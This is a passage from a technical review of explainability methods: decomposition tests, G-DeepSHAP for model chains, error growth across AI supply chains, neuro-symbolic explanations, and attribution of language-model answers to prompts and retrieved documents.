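The test also requires an explanation to be useful to its audience, which is a matter of judgment. The claim that 10,000 contributions add up meets the formal conditions and fails only this requirement. Two regulators could reasonably disagree about whether a regression with 200 variables meets it.

Even a small neural network has too many possible parts to search through. Merry and colleagues consider one with four inputs, two hidden layers of 16 neurons and one output, in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. It has $4\times16+16\times16+16\times1=336$ connections. Any subset of these connections could be a meaningful part, so there are $2^{336}$ candidates, or about $1.4\times10^{101}$.

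The number of subsets does not by itself make the network hard to divide into parts. A regression with 336 variables also has 336 connections, and therefore just as many subsets, but its parts are obvious because each connection runs separately to the final sum. The network is harder because everything in one layer mixes with everything in the next, so its structure doesn't indicate where to divide it. A sparse network, in which a neuron might feed only 3 of the 16 neurons in the next layer, has gaps between neurons that suggest where to divide it.

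Merry and colleagues present passing the test as sufficient but not necessary for a model to be explainable. A model that fails may be explainable in some other way, or may have a suitable division that nobody has found. They nevertheless state in their discussion that dense networks are not inherently explainable, which is a stronger claim than a sufficient test can support. It would be safer to say that nobody has yet explained dense networks to this standard.

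### A worked case from medicine

To show that the test works on a real model, Merry and colleagues applied it to PREDICT, which about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use to estimate a patient's risk of heart disease, stroke and related illness over the next five years. Its developers fitted it to the records of 401,752 patients. The model uses 12 facts about a patient and three interactions between them, with separate coefficients for men and women. It adds up the contributions to get a number $\eta$, and converts this into a risk:

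$$\text{risk}=1-S_0^{\,\exp(\eta)}$$

$S_0$ is the chance that a patient with reference values for every fact goes five years without such an illness, which is 0.9832 for women. A woman of 56 with average blood pressure and cholesterol, and reference values for everything else, has an $\eta$ of zero and a risk of 1.7 percent. Diabetes would add 0.544 to her $\eta$ and raise her risk to 2.9 percent.

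The explanation has 17 claims. Twelve cover the individual facts (for example, each year of age raises the risk by 7 to 8 percent). Four describe how the facts combine within each clinical group (demographics; blood pressure and cholesterol; smoking and other illnesses; and medication). The last describes how the four groups are added together and converted into a risk.

The interactions don't fit neatly into this structure. In PREDICT, diabetes roughly doubles the risk at age 40 but raises it by less than half at 70. This interaction crosses groups, because age belongs to the demographic group and diabetes to another. Merry and colleagues assign all of it to diabetes, which leaves the model's output unchanged and lets them say that the four groups simply add. The claim about the group that contains diabetes mentions the effect of age, but a doctor who read only the final claim, about how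 the groups add, would not learn of it. Splitting an interaction equally between two inputs, as Shapley values do, involves a similar choice.

Some of the claims also need more evidence than the model can provide. PREDICT assigns a 34 to 40 percent higher risk to patients who take blood pressure drugs. Merry and colleagues explain that doctors prescribe these drugs to people already at higher risk, so the drugs need not be the cause. This explanation is medically sensible, but the coefficients can't establish it because they show only what the model computes.

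The explanation also contains mistakes. Merry and colleagues claim that former smokers have a 15 to 25 percent higher risk than people who never smoked, but the coefficients they cite imply 9 percent for women and 8 percent for men. They also write that all the demographic coefficients are statistically significant, although they report no significant effect of family history in women. The test requires every claim to be valid, so the explanation fails as written. The mistakes are easy to correct, and PREDICT would presumably then pass. Each claim appears next to its evidence, so a reader can catch a mismatch without special tools.

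An AI tool produced the first draft in about 15 minutes, and Merry and colleagues then spent about two hours refining it. They also checked every claim by hand, but the paper has an unfilled placeholder for the hours this took. They argue that it doesn't matter how someone produces an explanation as long as people verify it. That seems right in principle, but here the errors remained after verification, even though the model has only 12 inputs. Merry and colleagues acknowledge that the work takes a lot of time and that no software yet exists to shorten it.

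### Passing credit back through a chain of models

When a system consists of several separate models, as in the bank's lending example, the boundaries between its parts are already defined. The obstacle is getting access to every model, because LIME and Kernel SHAP would need to run the whole chain, including the models that the credit and fraud companies keep secret.

Chen and colleagues designed a method called G-DeepSHAP for this situation. It starts at the end of the chain and works backwards. Suppose an applicant has a credit score of 600 and the baseline applicant has 700. The bank explains its own model and finds that the difference in credit scores lowered the applicant's result by 20 points. That is 0.2 points for each of the 100 points of difference. The credit company explains its own model in the same way and finds that late payments account for 80 of the 100 points and a short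 credit history for the other 20. Multiplying by 0.2 gives the effect on the bank's result, which is minus 16 for late payments and minus 4 for the short history. As a formula, for an input $j$ to the credit score $s$,

$$\phi_j=\phi_{j\to s}\;\frac{\phi_s}{s(x)-s(x')}$$

where $\phi_{j\to s}$ is the input's share of the difference in credit scores between the applicant $x$ and the baseline $x'$, and $\phi_s$ is the credit score's share of the difference in the bank's results. If the two credit scores are equal, the method sets the fraction to zero. A longer chain repeats the step for each model.

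To use this, the bank sends the credit company only the amount it attributed to the score. The credit company does the multiplication and sends back the amounts for its own inputs. No company has to share its model, but every company has to take part and use the same baseline applicants. The credit company would also reveal which of its inputs mattered, which it might prefer to keep private.

G-DeepSHAP repeats the calculation for many baselines and averages the results. An all-black baseline gives dark pixels too little credit, and Chen and colleagues found that averaging over 1,000 random training images corrects this. The choice of baselines also changes which question is being answered. When they explained a model's prediction of 15-year mortality for a 74-year-old man by comparing him with the general population, age and sex mattered most. When they compared him with other older men,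 sex was no longer important, age mattered less, and physical activity mattered much more. Companies that used different baselines would therefore be answering different questions, and multiplying their answers together would make no sense.

Chen and colleagues tested the lending chain on home equity loan data with 22 inputs. They replaced the five inputs that each method ranked highest with baseline values and measured how far the result moved. A better explanation should pick inputs that move the result further. G-DeepSHAP did about as well as the best methods that had access to every model, and was several orders of magnitude faster than they were. It was also about ten times as fast as LIME and much more accurate. In the chain that recognises handwritten zeros, G-DeepSHAP beat Kernel SHAP and LIME and matched IME, a slower sampling method for Shapley values.

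The last step in the chain can be the calculation of the error instead of a model, in which case the scores show which inputs made a prediction wrong. Chen and colleagues imitated a recording mistake by converting people's weights from kilograms to pounds in some of the later rounds of a health survey. The scores for the error clearly pointed to weight for people who died, but not for people who survived. The model predicted lower risk for heavier people, so the mistake only made its correct predictions for survivors more confident.

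G-DeepSHAP is fast, but its results only approximate Shapley values. Suppose the credit company's score adds two inputs, worth 10 and 5 points, and the bank's model counts only the points above 10. An applicant with 15 points gets a result of 5. Neither input alone would produce a result above 0, so exact Shapley values give each of them 2.5. G-DeepSHAP instead divides the 5 in proportion to the points, giving them about 3.3 and 1.7. These shares still add up to 5, but they are wrong because the two inputs interact only in the bank's model, where the credit company can't see the interaction. The results are exact when every model in the chain is linear.

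Chen and colleagues recommend the method mainly for finding faults and suggesting ideas to investigate. For high-stakes decisions, they prefer exact methods or simpler models, but concede that neither is feasible when several companies keep their models secret. Lending decisions are high-stakes and often involve several companies, so the approximation may be the best explanation an applicant can get.

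### How accuracy falls along the chain

Chains today are often longer than two stages. For example, a company may build a hiring tool on a service that scores candidates. That service may use another company's text extraction tool, which in turn uses a third company's software for reading scanned pages. In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) studied what happens to explanations in such a chain when each company explains only its own model.

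In one approach, each company explains its own model with a local linear explanation, such as one from LIME. It multiplies the explanation it receives by its own and passes the product on. If the explanations were exact and the models smooth, this would work by the chain rule from calculus. In practice, a company estimates its explanation by running its model on a limited number of altered inputs, so every explanation contains some error, and the multiplication carries that error forward.

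The simplest illustration is a steady loss. If the explanations at three stages each capture 90 percent of an effect, the combined explanation captures $0.9^3$, or 73 percent. After ten stages it captures 35 percent. The errors that Hopkins and colleagues analyse are random rather than steady, so they can push a score in either direction. For a chain of $d$ models, they prove that

$$e_{\text{end}}\le C^{\,d-1}\,e_{\text{start}}+K\sum_{\tau=1}^{d-1}C^{\,\tau-1}$$

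Here $e_{\text{start}}$ is the expected squared error in the explanation of the first model, $e_{\text{end}}$ is the expected squared error after the last one, and $C$ and $K$ are constants that depend on how strongly the models respond to their inputs and how noisy the explanations are. If $C$ is 2, lengthening the chain from three models to six raises the factor multiplying $e_{\text{start}}$ from 4 to 32.

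The growth is exponential only if $C$ is greater than 1. If the models in a chain respond weakly to their inputs and the explanations are precise, $C$ could be less than 1, and the errors would then stay bounded. Hopkins and colleagues show that the bound is tight, so the worst case can occur. They also give an example in which every model passes on its input unchanged. A correct explanation would give all the inputs equal importance, but small random errors at each stage make some inputs look more and more important than others as the chain grows.

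In the experiment, Hopkins and colleagues extended this to branching chains by building trees of small neural networks. Each network received the original 12 inputs and the outputs of the networks before it. They varied the number of levels and branches, and for 100 inputs in each of 50 trials, they compared the explanation that passed through the chain with a LIME explanation of the whole system. As the trees became deeper and wider, the two explanations pointed in increasingly different directions.

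They also measured how much a person following each explanation would have to change to get a different decision. The explanation from the chain consistently required a larger change, and the gap grew with the size of the tree. A rejected job applicant who followed it would work on the wrong things and have to change more than necessary.

The size of these effects probably doesn't carry over to real systems. The data were artificial, and the paper's highlighted results used only 50 altered inputs per explanation, while Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 in their timing tests for LIME. More samples would reduce the error at every stage. The explanation of the whole system was also a LIME estimate, so some of the disagreement came from random error in that estimate. The direction of the result is more reliable, since both the theorem and the experiment support it.

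G-DeepSHAP avoids part of this problem by calculating each stage's scores directly, instead of estimating them from random samples, and by guaranteeing that the total stays the same at every stage. But a correct total can still be divided wrongly, as the example with 10 and 5 points showed.

Hopkins and colleagues conclude that lawmakers who want to require explanations would have to limit the length and width of the chain, or demand more accurate explanations from companies near its start as the chain grows. Alternatively, the company at the end could run the earlier models itself, thousands of times for each explanation. That could raise its bill for using those models by several orders of magnitude.

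### Naming what passes between the parts

Every method so far assumes that the parts exchange numbers, and a number like a credit score means little to the person it describes. Explanation gets easier when the parts exchange something a person can name, as they do by design in *neuro-symbolic* systems. In these systems, a neural network turns raw data into named facts, such as "this cell contains a ghost", and the system applies written rules to those facts to reach an answer.

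*Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Paul, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses the named facts to explain such systems in two steps. It first explains the rules' answer in terms of the facts, then explains only the facts that the answer depended on. At both steps, an explanation is a smallest sufficient set of inputs. Fixing these inputs guarantees the same answer whatever the other inputs are, and leaving any one of them out would lose that guarantee. This is stronger than an attribution score, which guarantees nothing about other cases.

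One of their examples is a system that reads two handwritten binary numbers and decides whether the first is greater than the second. Given 000 and 101, it answers no. The first digit of each number is enough to settle this, because a three-digit binary number that starts with 0 is at most 3 and one that starts with 1 is at least 4. The second step therefore explains only why the network read the images of those two digits as 0 and 1, by finding the pixels that guarantee each reading.

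In a harder example, the system looks at a picture of a five-by-five grid from a Pac-Man-like game and finds the length of the shortest path to a flag that avoids the ghosts. To explain why the path is at least five steps long, the method starts with all the ghosts and removes them one at a time. If the shortest path stays the same length without a ghost, that ghost isn't needed in the explanation. On average, the explanations involved 18 percent of the cells, or four to five out of 25.

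Paul and colleagues compared several ways of explaining this task:

| System and method | Share of pixels in the explanation | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid system, two steps, full guarantee | 16% | 8 minutes |
| Hybrid system, two steps, SHAP for the second | 17% | 1 second |
| Hybrid system, SHAP on the whole | 5% | Nearly 21 hours |
| Purely neural system, SHAP | 70% | 5 minutes |

The smallest explanation was the least useful, because its pixels were scattered over all 25 cells and didn't show why the system gave its answer. SHAP doesn't try to find a sufficient set, so the sizes are only roughly comparable. The purely neural system was also less accurate than the hybrid system, scoring 89 percent on the test pictures against 100 percent, and it was too large for the formal method to handle in a reasonable time. The hybrid system's network could be much smaller because it only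 had to recognise one cell at a time.

The main restriction of Paul and colleagues' method is that the network must process each input independently, as it does with separate digits or cells. A language model that extracts facts from a contract doesn't work this way, since its attention heads mix information from the whole text and a single clause can affect several facts. For such a model, the guarantee that the combined explanation contains nothing unnecessary would not hold.

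Most vision networks go from pixels to an answer without labelled intermediate results. Schwalbe and Schels (2020), in *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, proposed looking for meaningful intermediate results inside an already trained network. ISO 26262 is a safety standard for car electronics. For example, a network that recognises pedestrians might have an internal state that indicates a head or a foot. An engineer could then split the network at that point and check separately whether the first part finds heads and whether the second part uses that information sensibly. The engineer could also test rules such as "a head usually belongs to a pedestrian".

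To find a concept, they train a linear detector on the activity of one layer. The detector learns a direction in that activity, and the layer's state lies far along it when the concept is present. They tried this on a network that classified traffic signs with 98.2 percent accuracy, and looked for the digits on speed limit signs. For the digit 3, they measured the overlap between the area the detector marked and the area the digit occupied, where 1 is a perfect match. Their best training procedure reached 0.47. The network's state carries some information about the digit, but 0.47 is a weak score for a concept as simple as a printed number in a fixed position.

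Even a perfect detector would not show whether the network uses the concept, since later layers could ignore it. Schwalbe and Schels suggested checking this with a derivative, which measures how much the output changes when the state moves along the concept's direction. They also proposed splitting the network by removing weak connections, cutting where the concepts appear, retraining the pieces if necessary, and assessing each piece separately. They did not try this, and whether the pieces would still behave like the original was unknown.

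### When a network can be split

Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, address this question for classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. They try to divide a classifier into one smaller network per class. Each small network scores how well the input fits its class, and the class with the highest score becomes the prediction. The split succeeds only if the small networks together make nearly the same decisions as the original and really differ from one another.

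Overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether the decisions are the same. Most inputs are easy, so a damaged classifier can agree with the original on nearly all of them while treating the difficult ones quite differently. Lee and colleagues therefore look at inputs near the decision boundary, where a small change would lead to a different class. They find them by the margin

$$m(x)=z_{\text{top}}(x)-z_{\text{second}}(x)$$

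which is the gap between the original classifier's two highest scores. They take the fifth of the inputs with the smallest margins, and allow the split version to disagree with the original on at most 10 percent of them.

Requiring the networks to differ rules out copying the whole classifier for each class, which would preserve every decision and explain nothing. Lee and colleagues require each small network to drop at least 30 percent of the original units, such as neurons. Any two small networks may share at most half of the distinct units they use between them.

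SAVED starts with one copy of the classifier per class. To generate extra inputs near the boundary, it alters an input until its class changes, then repeatedly halves the distance between the two versions until they lie just on either side. It uses these inputs to learn which units each copy can do without. The original weights stay fixed, so the small networks are pieces of the original rather than newly trained substitutes. Finally, SAVED checks the two requirements.

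Lee and colleagues applied SAVED to BERT-small, a small language model, on two tasks: sorting DBPedia-14 texts into 14 classes and AG News articles into four. They also applied it to two image classifiers, ResNet-34 and DeiT-small, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For comparison, they split the DBPedia classifier with Wanda, a standard method for shrinking networks.

| Network and task | Disagreement near the boundary (limit 10%) | Largest overlap (limit 50%) | Result |
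|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small, DBPedia-14 | 5.2% | 36% | Pass |
| BERT-small, AG News | 21.3% | 40% | Fail |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | Above the limit | Within the limit | Fail |
| DeiT-small, CIFAR-10 | Above the limit | Within the limit | Fail |
| BERT-small, DBPedia-14, split with Wanda | 1.0% | 99% | Fail |

Wanda's result shows why both requirements are necessary. It preserved the decisions almost perfectly, but only because it kept nearly the same units for every class. In every configuration that Lee and colleagues tried with the image classifiers, the decisions likewise stayed the same only when the pieces overlapped almost completely.

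Lee and colleagues conclude that language networks can largely be split in this way, but that image networks are hard to split. They suggest that a language network stores information about each class in a few specific places, while an image network spreads it over features that many classes share. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for the contrast is thin. Splitting worked on only one of the two language tasks, and both image classifiers used the same set of photographs. The failure on AG News shows that the task matters as well as the type of network. Lee and colleagues suggest that with only four classes, each piece has to cover a broader range of meanings, though they note that the two tasks also differ in subject and vocabulary. The image results might also differ with another method of splitting or with looser limits.

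Even the successful split produced small networks of uneven quality. For the worst of the 14 classes, the network on its own disagreed with the original on 51 percent of the difficult inputs. The networks still worked together because the final answer depends on which of the 14 scores is highest, so the others could compensate for a weak one. But an engineer could not rely on that network when reusing or checking it separately.

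A successful split also falls short of the test of Merry and colleagues. It shows which units are enough to recognise a class, and the rule for combining the scores is simple. But each piece is still a neural network whose inner workings need an explanation, even though it has only half the original units.

The method also depends on having a short, fixed list of classes. For a language model, the nearest equivalent of a class is a token, so splitting the model by class would produce one piece for each of the tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary. Those pieces would explain only the choice of a single token in an answer that may contain several hundred.

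## Tracing generated text back to the prompt

An attribution method divides a single output number, such as a credit score, among the model's inputs. A language model returns text, so anyone explaining its answer must first turn that text into a number, then decide which pieces of the prompt to divide it among. Both decisions affect the result.

### Choosing a number

One option is to explain a single token. Suppose the legal research tool has written "The court will apply the" and the next token is "undue". An analyst can remove a case from the search results and measure how the probability of "undue" changes. This measurement is precise, but it covers only one word, and the model could have stated the same rule in a sentence that begins differently.

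Another option is to explain a whole statement. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, use the probability that the model would write exactly the tokens in that statement:

$$f=p(r_i,\dots,r_j\mid C,Q,r_1,\dots,r_{i-1})$$

Here $C$ is the supplied material, $Q$ is the question, $r_i$ to $r_j$ are the tokens of the statement, and the earlier $r$'s are the part of the answer before it. If a statement has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, its probability is the product, 0.36. The analyst feeds the model the existing answer and reads off the probabilities, so the model doesn't have to write anything new. However, the same rule worded differently counts as a different statement.

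A third option is to compare whole answers by meaning. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) removes part of the prompt and has the model write a new answer. A second, smaller model converts the old and new answers into lists of numbers, whose similarity is the score. This method tolerates rewording, but it depends on how the second model represents meaning. "The undue burden standard applies" and "the undue burden standard no longer applies" might score as similar, though to a lawyer they mean opposite things.

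A further complication in explaining one statement at a time is that the earlier part of the answer stays in place. If the first sentence of an answer describes *Reynolds* and the second states the standard, removing *Reynolds* from the prompt may barely affect the second sentence, because the first sentence still gives the model information about the case. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) addresses this by tracing influence from the prompt through the text already generated. It reports that this method beat direct attribution in all 40 comparisons on two datasets, by 11 percent on average, with two models of 8 billion parameters.

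### Removing part of a prompt

The pieces of the prompt can be tokens, sentences or whole documents. Tokens give the most detail, but removing one can do more than take information away. Deleting "not" from "The court did not overrule the case" reverses the meaning, and deleting "overrule" leaves a sentence that rarely occurs in ordinary text. The model's output for a broken sentence may reveal little about how it used the intact one.

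*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) formally defines an attribution as faithful only if its scores predict what happens when someone alters the input and training prepared the model for inputs altered in that way. Removing whole documents comes closest to meeting the second condition, since a prompt with 19 retrieved passages looks much like a prompt with 20. Removing sentences meets it less well, because a later "it" can be left with nothing to refer to.

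Scores for whole documents are also easier for a lawyer to act on. But a score for a 30-page judgment doesn't show which paragraph mattered, so an analyst may want to score the documents first and then the sentences in the few that matter.

### The cost of exact Shapley values

Exact Shapley values require the model's output for every combination of inputs. With 20 retrieved passages there are $2^{20}$ combinations, or 1,048,576. At one second per run, explaining a single answer would take 12 days. Naudot and colleagues compare four ways to compute scores, and their formulas give these costs for 20 passages:

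| Method | Model runs | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, new run each time | 20,971,520 | Scores may not add up to the total |
| Shapley values, stored results | 1,048,576 | Hides how much answers vary |
| Sliding window of three passages | Up to 144 | Most combinations of distant passages |
| Leave-one-out | 21 | All combinations except the full set and the full set minus one |

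The difference between the first two rows comes from random sampling. In the earlier example, a scorer returned 10 with input A alone, 20 with B alone and 50 with both, so A was worth 20 and B was worth 30. The calculation uses the result for A alone twice, adding it for A and subtracting it for B, so it cancels in the total. A language model that samples its answers might return 10 for A alone the first time and 14 the second. A would still get 20, but B would get 28, and the total would be 48 instead of 50.

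Storing and reusing each result makes the scores add up again and cuts the number of runs by a factor of 20. However, each stored result is still one random draw, so another analyst who started afresh would get different scores. Naudot and colleagues also warn that stored results can make the model look less random than it is. Averaging several answers for each combination reduces the noise, but ten answers per combination would take more than ten million runs.

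They also show that all four methods give a score of zero to an input that never changes the output. This guarantee applies only if the measured output is identical with and without the input in every combination tested. When answers are random, sampling alone will usually produce small differences, so an irrelevant passage will tend to get a small nonzero score.

Leave-one-out removes one passage at a time. It takes little compute but misjudges passages whose effects depend on each other. If an answer needs both a statute and a case that interprets it, removing either one ruins the answer, so each gets full credit. If two cases state the same rule, removing either one changes nothing, so both get zero.

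As a compromise, the sliding window computes Shapley values for three neighboring passages at a time while keeping the rest in place, then moves along by one and averages the values. Two passages that contribute equally can get different scores because they have different neighbors, so the order of the search results affects the explanation.

Naudot and colleagues tested the methods on prompts that listed 4 to 10 symptoms and asked gpt-4.1-mini for the likely disease. They used the first method in the table as the standard. Stored results agreed with it most consistently, leave-one-out's agreement fluctuated, and the sliding window fell in between. However, the standard was itself random, and 10 short symptoms are very different from 20 passages of case law.

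Analysts can avoid some of this noise by scoring the probability of a fixed answer instead of generating new ones. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* that these probabilities can still shift slightly between runs because graphics processors add numbers in varying orders. The model might also have given a different answer, which would need its own explanation.

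### Averaging over possible words

Shilpika and colleagues have a different way to deal with broken prompts. They keep a word's position in the prompt but treat the word as unknown, and average over everything that could have stood there:

$$A=\log\frac{p(r\mid \text{prompt})}{\sum_w p(w\mid \text{rest of prompt})\;p(r\mid \text{prompt with } w)}$$

Here $r$ is the response, and the sum covers every token $w$ in the vocabulary. A language model predicts only forwards, so it doesn't directly give the probability of a word given the text on both sides. The method uses Bayes' rule to multiply the probability of $w$ after the earlier words by the probability of the later words after $w$, then rescales the products to sum to one.

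Suppose three words could fill a position, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The actual word is the first, and the response has a probability of 0.8 with it, 0.1 with the second word and 0.05 with the third. The weighted average is $0.4+0.03+0.01=0.44$, and the score is $\log(0.8/0.44)$, or about 0.6. A negative score means that the actual word makes the response less probable than this average.

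The averaging gives nearly all the weight to words that fit the surrounding text, so broken sentences hardly count. But if the rest of the prompt makes "burden" 98 percent likely after "undue", the score for "burden" can't exceed about 0.02, even if every other word would have made the response impossible. A score near zero can therefore mean either that the word didn't matter or that it was easy to guess. A phrase that decides a legal question could go unnoticed because each of its words is predictable from the others.

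The method has helped repair prompts. One prompt labeled a text "Passage" and asked when the Cassini space probe was launched. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave a garbled response that contained the right year. The tokenizer had split "Passage" in two, and the second half, "age", had a negative score. Changing the label to "Sentence" made the response coherent. The nonsense label "Passentence" worked equally well, which suggests that a familiar piece of a word affected the response more than the label's meaning did.

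In tests on six models of up to 1.7 billion parameters and seven short prompts, Shilpika and colleagues found that the method usually outperformed or came close to five others, including LIME. It has no settings to choose, which removes one source of disagreement between analysts. However, it requires a lot of computation because it sums over the whole vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 40-token prompt requires scoring two million texts. Shilpika and colleagues suggest restricting the sum to the most probable words, but leave this for later work. The method also needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial products don't reveal.

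### Why attention weights are a weak guide

A language model computes attention weights in every run, so using them as importance scores costs almost nothing. They show how much each head draws on each earlier position, and a picture of them looks like a map of what the model read. The problem is visible in the weighted mix that a head brings to position $i$:

$$z_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here $v_j$ is the contents of position $j$, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is its weight. A large weight on a position with small contents adds little. After the first layer, the contents of a position also include information from other positions, so attention to the word "the" may carry the meaning of the clause before it. Later layers may not use the information the head moved.

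Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention can serve as an explanation. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) recount that Jain and Wallace found that attention weights correlated poorly with other measures of importance and could often be changed without substantially changing the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that this didn't rule out attention as an explanation, because whether it counts as one depends on what one expects an explanation to do. Most of these experiments used classifiers rather than models that generate text.

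In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) increased the attention on articles, prepositions and punctuation in four text generators, by 16 to 24 percent where they measured it. This had no effect on two models, seemed to make one slightly worse, and produced gains and losses in the fourth that roughly canceled out. Inserting commas at clause boundaries did improve predictions, so these tokens do matter. Dangal and Shakya conclude that their effect comes from the information stored at their positions, not from the amount of attention they receive.

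However, the intervention was small in absolute terms, raising the average attention weight on such a token from 1.1 to 1.4 percent in one model. The researchers also didn't confirm the increase at the longer distances where they looked for effects. The result is evidence against treating average attention as a measure of importance, but a stronger intervention might have changed the output.

Attention does contain useful information if one knows which heads to look at. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry give the example of a question about a football player's shortest field goal. One head put high weights on the three distances in the text, and two others put theirs on unrelated words. Their method, AT2, learns how far to rely on each head:

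$$\text{score}(s)=\sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,\mathrm{Attn}_{\ell h}(s)$$

Here $\mathrm{Attn}_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention from head $h$ in layer $\ell$ to a piece of text $s$ while the model writes the statement. AT2 chooses the coefficients $\theta$ so that the scores predict the effect of removing pieces of text. Training takes about 64,000 model runs, but explaining a new answer then takes less than half the time of one run. The scores were about as accurate as those from methods that repeat the removals for every answer. Simple averages of attention did much worse, especially on Phi-3.5-mini, so attention was a reliable guide only when removal experiments had been used to weight the heads.

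### A comparison on short sentences

*Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) compared integrated gradients, SHAP and attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers into one score per token. Despite its title, the paper tested these methods on DistilBERT, which has only about 66 million parameters. The task was SST-2, which involves labeling short English sentences as positive or negative.

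Integrated gradients gave the most stable results and highlighted words such as "wonderful" and "engaging". Attention rollout was fastest but often highlighted punctuation and the marker that opens every input. SHAP found some relevant words, but its scores were noisy and changed with the background data.

This is weak evidence about models that write legal answers. DistilBERT chooses between two labels rather than generating text, so the problem of choosing a number doesn't arise. Kancharla judged the explanations by inspection and counted one as faithful if it highlighted words that plausibly influence the prediction. That test is closer to measuring plausibility than faithfulness, and it favors any method that picks out emotional adjectives, whether or not the model relied on them. Some of SHAP's instability may come from how Kancharla had to reshape the text for SHAP to process it.

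The ranking may not hold for generated text either. In the tests of AT2, a gradient method simpler than integrated gradients consistently did worse than removing text. Integrated gradients might do better than that method, but Kancharla's experiment can't show whether they do.

### Attributing an answer to retrieved documents

Retrieval makes the problem easier, because the search tool has already divided much of the prompt into documents. ContextCite (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues) adapts LIME to this setting. It removes sentences or documents at random, half of them on average, and measures the probability the model then assigns to the chosen statement. After at least 32 repetitions, it fits a linear model to the results, as LIME does.

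The linear model predicts $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ instead of the probability $p$, because a sum of scores can fall below 0 or above 1 and a probability can't. The fitting procedure sets most coefficients to exactly zero, which suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, the supplied article had 98 sentences, and 32 runs were enough to find the two sentences that mattered. Removing both had nearly the same effect as adding together the effects of removing each one separately, as a linear model assumes.

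Across three datasets and two models, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat leave-one-out, average attention, a gradient method and a method that compares meanings. The tests measured whether the scores predict the effect of removing text. They support using the scores for that purpose, but would not reveal cases where removal itself is misleading. When researchers hid malicious instructions in the supplied text, ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential piece more than 95 percent of the time.

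*TracLLM* (2025) finds that ContextCite does less well at tracing answers to their sources in long contexts. Compute is also a concern if a tool has to explain every answer. *Jevidence* (2026) counts 129 model runs per question for 128 removals, including the original run. It instead trains a shared attribution model in advance, as AT2 does. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation needed for leave-one-out, partly by using a smaller model as a stand-in, but finds that smaller stand-ins give less faithful scores.

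Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, prove that the number of runs needn't grow with the length of the prompt. Their algorithm estimates every leave-one-out score at once, from gradients of the model's response to partly muted tokens. The number of runs grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error, so halving the error slightly more than doubles the number of runs. They also prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access can beat this rate.

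The guarantee requires the model to be "stable", meaning roughly that the more complicated effects of muting tokens shrink quickly. Liaw and colleagues found behavior consistent with this in Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, on a small retrieval task. We don't know whether larger models are stable on long legal prompts. Even perfectly estimated leave-one-out scores have the method's weaknesses, including a score of zero for each of two cases that state the same rule.

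### Removing a case from the legal tool

Suppose a law firm runs the legal tool on its own model, so an engineer can repeat the experiment at will. The search returns 20 passages, including one from *Reynolds*, and the tool answers that the undue burden standard applies. The model gives that statement a probability of 0.90 with all 20 passages, but only 0.15 when the engineer removes the *Reynolds* passage. The engineer can conclude that the model used *Reynolds* when it produced the statement.

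The test does not show that *Reynolds* supports the answer. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues distinguish contributive attribution, which finds the sources that caused a statement, from corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support it. A source can do one without the other. If a model misreads a case, the case can influence an answer it does not support. A model that answers from memory may also cite a case that supports the answer but had no influence on it. Removing a case can also change an answer that mentions the case only to distinguish it.

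The two kinds of attribution can be combined. In one experiment, ContextCite identified the sentences that most influenced Llama-3-8B's answer, and the model then judged from those sentences alone whether its answer was correct. The model separated right answers from wrong ones much better this way than when it saw all the supplied text. But this would not catch the *Reynolds* error, because the passage does describe the undue burden standard and nothing in it indicates that the Supreme Court later overruled *Casey*.

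If the probability instead stays at 0.90 without *Reynolds*, the result is harder to interpret. The model may have learned the standard in training, or another of the 20 passages may also state it. The second explanation is a serious possibility because judges constantly quote earlier judgments. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) makes a similar point about Shapley values, noting that it is unrealistic to treat documents as independent when a search retrieved them for the same question.

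Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how often such repetition misleads. They took questions about long documents in which the necessary fact appeared more than once, and hid either one statement of the fact or all of them. Depending on the model, 41 to 56 percent of the correct answers survived when one statement was hidden but not when all were. Someone who hid only one statement would have wrongly concluded that these answers didn't depend on the fact. Each figure is based on only 25 to 32 questions, but the effect was large in all four models.

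The engineer should therefore also remove every passage that states the standard. If the probability then falls sharply, the answer depended on the retrieved text, though Yuan and colleagues point out that no such test can identify which copy the model used. If the probability stays high, the model probably took the standard from its training or inferred it from the remaining text. This may be common, since GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest of the four models, still answered 53 percent of the questions correctly after the researchers hid every copy they had found of the relevant fact.

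## Reading the internal parts of a language model

Removing passages from a prompt can show that a language model relied on something other than the retrieved text, but not what it relied on instead. To find that out, researchers in mechanistic interpretability intervene in the model's computation. They choose which internal parts to study and then measure what those parts do. They agree much more about how to measure the parts than about which parts to choose.

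### Switching parts off and swapping their outputs

The basic experiment is ablation. An analyst picks a prompt, a part of the network such as an attention head or a neuron, and a number to measure, such as the probability of one token. The analyst runs the model normally, then again with the part switched off, and takes the difference in that number as the part's effect.

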